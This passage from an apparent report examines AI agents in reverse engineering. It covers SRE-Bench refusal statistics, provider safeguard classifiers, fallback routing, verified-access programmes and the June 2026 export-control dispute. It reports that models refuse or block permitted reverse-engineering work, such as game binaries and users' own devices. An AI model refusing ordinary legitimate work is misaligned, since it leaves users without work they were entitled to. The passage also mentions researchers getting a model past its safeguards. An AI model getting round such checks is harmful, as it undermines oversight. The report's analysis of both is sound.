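The claim that agents work alone is mostly true of steering. Three of the five cases involved none, and even in the fast16 test Sol needed much less than its predecessors. The claim is less true of how the tasks were set up. One extra sentence about the grading raised Opus 5.5's score on SRE-Bench, and the fast16 models started with a method that experts had spent years developing. The claim is false for checking in all five cases. Each agent's answer was checked by a person or an automatic grader, or against an existing expert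 analysis. Without the grader, nobody could have told GPT-6 Astra's right answers on SRE-Bench from its wrong ones.

The need for an expert checker therefore depends on whether a computer can test the answer. When it can, as with a decompressor, an agent can work overnight and a novice can confirm the result. Most fingerprinting answers are harder to test, and an author's identity usually can't be tested at all. Project Ire's sample contained a threat actor's name in plain text, but the agent did not attribute the malware to anyone. That was sensible because an attacker can easily plant a name, though Microsoft may have designed the agent to classify behaviour and leave attribution to people.

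The fast16 analysts expect one expert to get far more done by supervising agents. Checking the agents' output could then become the slowest part of the work. At its Debian rate, RelicBOM would produce about 1,100 records from 1,000 firmware files in a couple of hours. An expert who spent five minutes on each record would need more than 90 hours to check them all.

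## Dual-use concerns, refusals and access rules

An agent can help an investigator only if its maker allows the work. AI companies restrict some security tasks because the same answer can help someone fix a system or break into it. Reverse engineering is close to the limit of what they allow, so a model that does very well in laboratory tests may still refuse the same task for a paying customer.

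### Who else can use the answer

An auditor can use a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's libraries and their versions, to find which libraries in a router's firmware need updating. An attacker can look up the same versions in a public database of security flaws and choose a target. Nobody can write an SBOM that helps only the auditor, because both need the same library names and version numbers.

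In a post about its safeguards, Anthropic accepts that attackers can sometimes build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. It still agrees with security professionals' long-held view that responsible disclosure does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix. That argument depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. It is stronger for a vendor that finds an old copy of zlib in a product it still supports than for a device whose maker has gone out of business, since the device's owner may have no update to install.

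Compiled binaries matter to both attackers and defenders. Spence and colleagues cite the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, where 46.5% of entries come from vendors that don't release their source code. They also cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious files a day.

Knowing how a compiler treated a program is probably less useful to an attacker, but it can still help. An attacker who notices the deleted instruction in the Apache password tool described earlier learns that the password is worth looking for, although an auditor can use the same finding to have the instruction restored.

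Author identification helps investigators link malware to a suspect. It could also expose a developer who publishes a privacy tool under a false name to avoid punishment by their government. Unlike a publicly known flaw in a library, which the vendor can patch, this exposure can't be undone. Unreliable methods are dangerous too, since a government looking for a dissident might act on a wrong name.

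Reverse engineering has a similar split between people who repair their own devices and people who copy other companies' products. *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) describes both. In October 2026, people were using AI agents to revive exercise mirrors and remove ads from baby monitors. One person gave Claude Code the model number of their parents' TV. The agent found the TV on the home network, removed 25 of the manufacturer's software packages and wrote a new home screen.

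In the same article, someone who claims to make guitar pedals says AI decompiled three competitors' products in 72 hours, well enough to resell them. The claim is unverified, but the project Reverse Engineer Anything openly encourages this kind of use. Its users can pick a feature they like in an app and have an agent build a version for their own product.

Someone repairing a device and someone copying one may send an agent nearly the same request. They differ in what they own and what they do with the result, which a model usually can't check. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, points out that licences and copyright law decide whether someone may take firmware apart, whichever model they use.

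### Refusals on SRE-Bench

SRE-Bench has the best available figures on how often safeguards stop reverse engineering. With its usual safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing to grade in 81 of 262 runs (31%). Spence and colleagues attribute this to frequent refusals on cybersecurity grounds, although the tasks don't centre on exploits. They say the refusals raise concerns about the model's practical usefulness for reverse engineering.

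The last column below counts every ungraded run as a failure:

| Model | Ungraded runs | Fully solved, graded runs only | Fully solved, all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81 (30.9%) | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 (3.1%) | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 (14.9%) | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 (2.3%) | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
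| Grok 4.5 | 44 (16.8%) | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If ungraded runs count as zero, GPT-6 Astra still solves far more binaries than any other model, but its lead in mean score nearly disappears. Astra averages about 3.8 points out of 6 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3.6. A customer who needs some answer for every file might therefore gain less from Astra than its headline score suggests.

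Some runs are missing because the model ran out of room for text, not because it refused. Grok 4.5 accounted for most of these, so its 44 missing runs are weak evidence about its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have run out of room, since it needed fewer steps per binary than any other model and, without safeguards, solved all six firmware binaries on every attempt.

GPT-6 Astra's refusals depended heavily on the type of program. Its runs on all 64 game binaries and all 6 firmware binaries are missing. Only 11 runs are missing for the other 192 binaries, so at least 53 of the 64 runs on imitation malware went ahead. The reported averages imply that most of those 11 missing runs were on the network program.

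The reasons for this pattern are unclear. The firmware refusals are the easiest to explain, because the agent has to forge an authentication token and take full control of a locked device. Cleaning up after malware is plainly defensive. The game refusals are harder to explain, because the agent only has to find hidden features in a harmless dungeon game. A safeguard may have misclassified this as an attempted break-in, but this is a guess.

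Protecting a binary against analysis made little difference to how often runs went ungraded. Leaving out games and firmware, 8 of GPT-6 Astra's 96 runs on protected binaries went ungraded, compared with 3 of 96 on unprotected ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, 17 of 128 runs on protected binaries went ungraded, as did 22 of the other 134. These models evidently didn't refuse simply because someone had tried to make a program hard to analyse.

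### What Anthropic's safeguards cover

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or answers and block them. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, sabotage, stealing data | Block |
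| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, identifying systems or people from public sources | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Malware reverse engineering, installing patches, questions about old flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

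Fingerprinting isn't on the list. Asking who wrote a piece of malware seems to fall under malware reverse engineering, which is benign. Unmasking an anonymous developer is closer to identifying people, which Anthropic considers low-risk, although the developer might consider the risk higher. Listing a program's libraries could count as routine maintenance or as the first step in a search for flaws.

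With Opus 5, Anthropic began treating source code and binaries differently. All users can search source code for vulnerabilities with the model, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled binaries because it is "more commonly used offensively". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "binary-based vulnerability scanning", penetration testing and exploit writing as work that may trigger a switch to an older model.

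The distinction makes some sense, because a company that wants to check its own software usually has the source code. But firmware auditors, malware analysts and people who buy closed-source software typically don't. Naming a library is a different task from finding a flaw in it. An auditor's request to list the libraries in a binary that have known vulnerabilities falls between the two, and the published rules don't make clear how a classifier would treat it.

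A flagged request often gets an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the Claude Code manual, cybersecurity requests flagged on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged on Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5. The user sees a notice, and the session stays on the older model until the user changes it. Customers whose own software calls Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

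The loss of ability is probably large. Anthropic says Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 "across the board", and Opus 5 itself scored far below Opus 5.5 on SRE-Bench, though Opus 5.5 ran under easier conditions. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's assessment that Opus 4.8 was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity. Someone who chooses Opus 5.5 for a difficult binary could therefore end up with a much weaker model partway through the analysis.

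Switching also complicates testing. If a researcher ran a fingerprinting test in Claude Code and recorded only the answers, Opus 5.5's score might include answers from Opus 4.8. The researcher would have to check which model answered each question.

The warnings are strongest for Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells users to expect high fallback rates even in routine security work. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text inside a suspicious binary could trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless.

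Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of how accurate the classifiers are. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in the categories where false alarms are rarest. As of September 2026, those categories did not include cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's checks and account limits

OpenAI also runs extra automated checks on some cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, Codex and its API. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check can delay an answer or stop the product from showing it. A notice about a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. An earlier version of the page, written for GPT-5.6, included the wording of a message that offers users a faster but possibly less capable model.

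Repeated flags can affect a whole account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, in April 2026, Codex sent flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2. After several flags, it could send all of a user's requests there. Vaughan also found dozens of reported false alarms, many from ordinary software development. For API customers, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold.

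Account limits could be a particular problem for fingerprinting at scale. A single false alarm blocks one answer, but a company that checks thousands of firmware files might trigger enough false alarms to lose access to the model for its other work too.

### Complaints in autumn 2026

In the weeks after Reverse Engineer Anything became popular, complaints spread among Claude Code users that safety checks had stopped their work. Koebler (2026) collected many of them on 10 November in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, including a thread in the project's chat group about Claude "refusing to decompile anything". Cornelißen found similar reports in Claude Code's issue tracker going back to September. One user had been analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another had been studying a retro game with Ghidra.

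The reports about Codex were more serious because they involved action against users' accounts. One user who had reverse engineered Samsung TVs reported a ban for "cyber abuse". He said he had never used OpenAI's models to exploit a flaw. Others reported warnings or restrictions after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was on the way. Cornelißen found no official statement or policy change accompanying the post, but OpenAI's Codex documentation acknowledges that legitimate work can trigger a safeguard.

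Anthropic, by contrast, describes many of its model switches as intended. It says penetration testing and security contests trigger them frequently, often on the first request, and calls this "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". A Claude user whose request is switched keeps the account but may have to do the work with Opus 4.8.

Koebler argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. The published rules give little support for this, since neither company officially bans reverse engineering and Anthropic puts game modding outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. A simpler explanation is that taking apart a smart TV's software looks like the start of an attack, and a classifier can't tell who owns the TV, so it blocks owners too.

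Nor do the complaints show how common such blocks are, because users whose requests went through had no reason to post about it.

### Verified access

Both companies relax some safeguards for users who prove who they are. Proof of identity provides information that classifiers lack. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with whose authorisation.

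Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
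| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review involving the US government | None |

Most fingerprinting would presumably fall under Defense Access. An individual needs a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to provide its registration details and confirm that it uses security measures such as multi-factor authentication. In most cases Anthropic also keeps members' data to look for misuse. Analysts who handle confidential firmware may find this data retention harder to accept than the identity check.

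In return, approved users get Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards. Access to Mythos is a big change for individuals, since in June Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company's help page for Opus 5.5 still lists Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the programme, but the October rules include it and are probably more recent.

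Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug-bounty research. A consultant who examines a client's firmware needs separate approval. The programme is open to security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers, but its description doesn't mention hobbyists who want to repair a TV. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for work their level allows.

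Approval can be quick. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, applying to the programme and being approved a few days later.

OpenAI's equivalent began as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users can verify their identity online and companies can request access for a whole team. Security researchers can also express interest in an invitation-only programme with more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI hoped that very few users would need special access, but the autumn complaints suggest that more reverse engineers need it than the company expected. Cornelißen mentions a newer scheme for verified defensive work, Daybreak Blue, which also doesn't guarantee approval.

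It isn't clear how much verification improves results. SRE-Bench tested models with their usual safeguards and with none, and verified users face a level of safeguards somewhere in between.

### The dispute over broad safeguards

Anthropic has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, each one it missed could help an attacker. When it also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, most mistakes at the edge of that band let through something routine. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but considered it an acceptable tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

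This argument is strongest for abilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. The two Chinese models on SRE-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.2, fully solved almost none of the binaries, while GPT-6 Astra solved more than half despite its refusals. Restrictions on the best models therefore withhold a valuable ability.

The argument is weaker for basic fingerprinting. RelicBOM identified software with a small open-weight model, and ordinary scanners have long been able to find the versions of common libraries. For vulnerabilities, Anthropic aims to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. By the same standard, it would have little reason to block a request for a list of libraries.

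The harm to defenders became a public issue in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

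Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling on the Trump administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Other researchers warned that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools, so American defenders could lose abilities their adversaries kept.

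Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. She said the prompts were designed to support defensive work and that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Later events partly supported the critics. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the original problem was minor, but Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings didn't appear unique to its models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the kind of problem Moussouris had predicted.

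The letter concerned a government order, so signing it doesn't imply opposition to the companies' own classifiers. It was about finding vulnerabilities, but its central worry also applies to fingerprinting. Defenders who follow the rules lose a tool, while attackers may have other ways to get the same information.

As a compromise, providers could give users results instead of direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. A fingerprinting service could similarly take in firmware and return only an SBOM. That would make it harder to steer the model towards an attack, but the SBOM would still be as useful to an attacker as to an auditor.

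### Refusals on fingerprinting requests

No published study seems to have measured how often models refuse to identify a compiler, a library or an author. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure covers all uses of the model. GPT-6 Astra's 31% on SRE-Bench includes tasks that go far beyond naming a component, such as taking control of a device.

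In the PyXSieve study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote acceptable version rules for most of the libraries, so refusals can't have been very common. This is only a hint of how often models would refuse to examine an unknown binary, because working on a named library with public source code looks less suspicious.

Refusal rates would probably vary with the file as well as the question. Asking which compiler built a printer driver seems unlikely to cause concern, but the same question about live malware might trigger a classifier because of text in the file. Questions about authorship could also raise privacy concerns unrelated to cybersecurity.

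A proper test would ask each model the same questions about ordinary programs, firmware and malware, with and without verified access. It would also count refusals, switches to weaker models and account restrictions separately. The results might soon be out of date, because both companies are still adjusting their safeguards.
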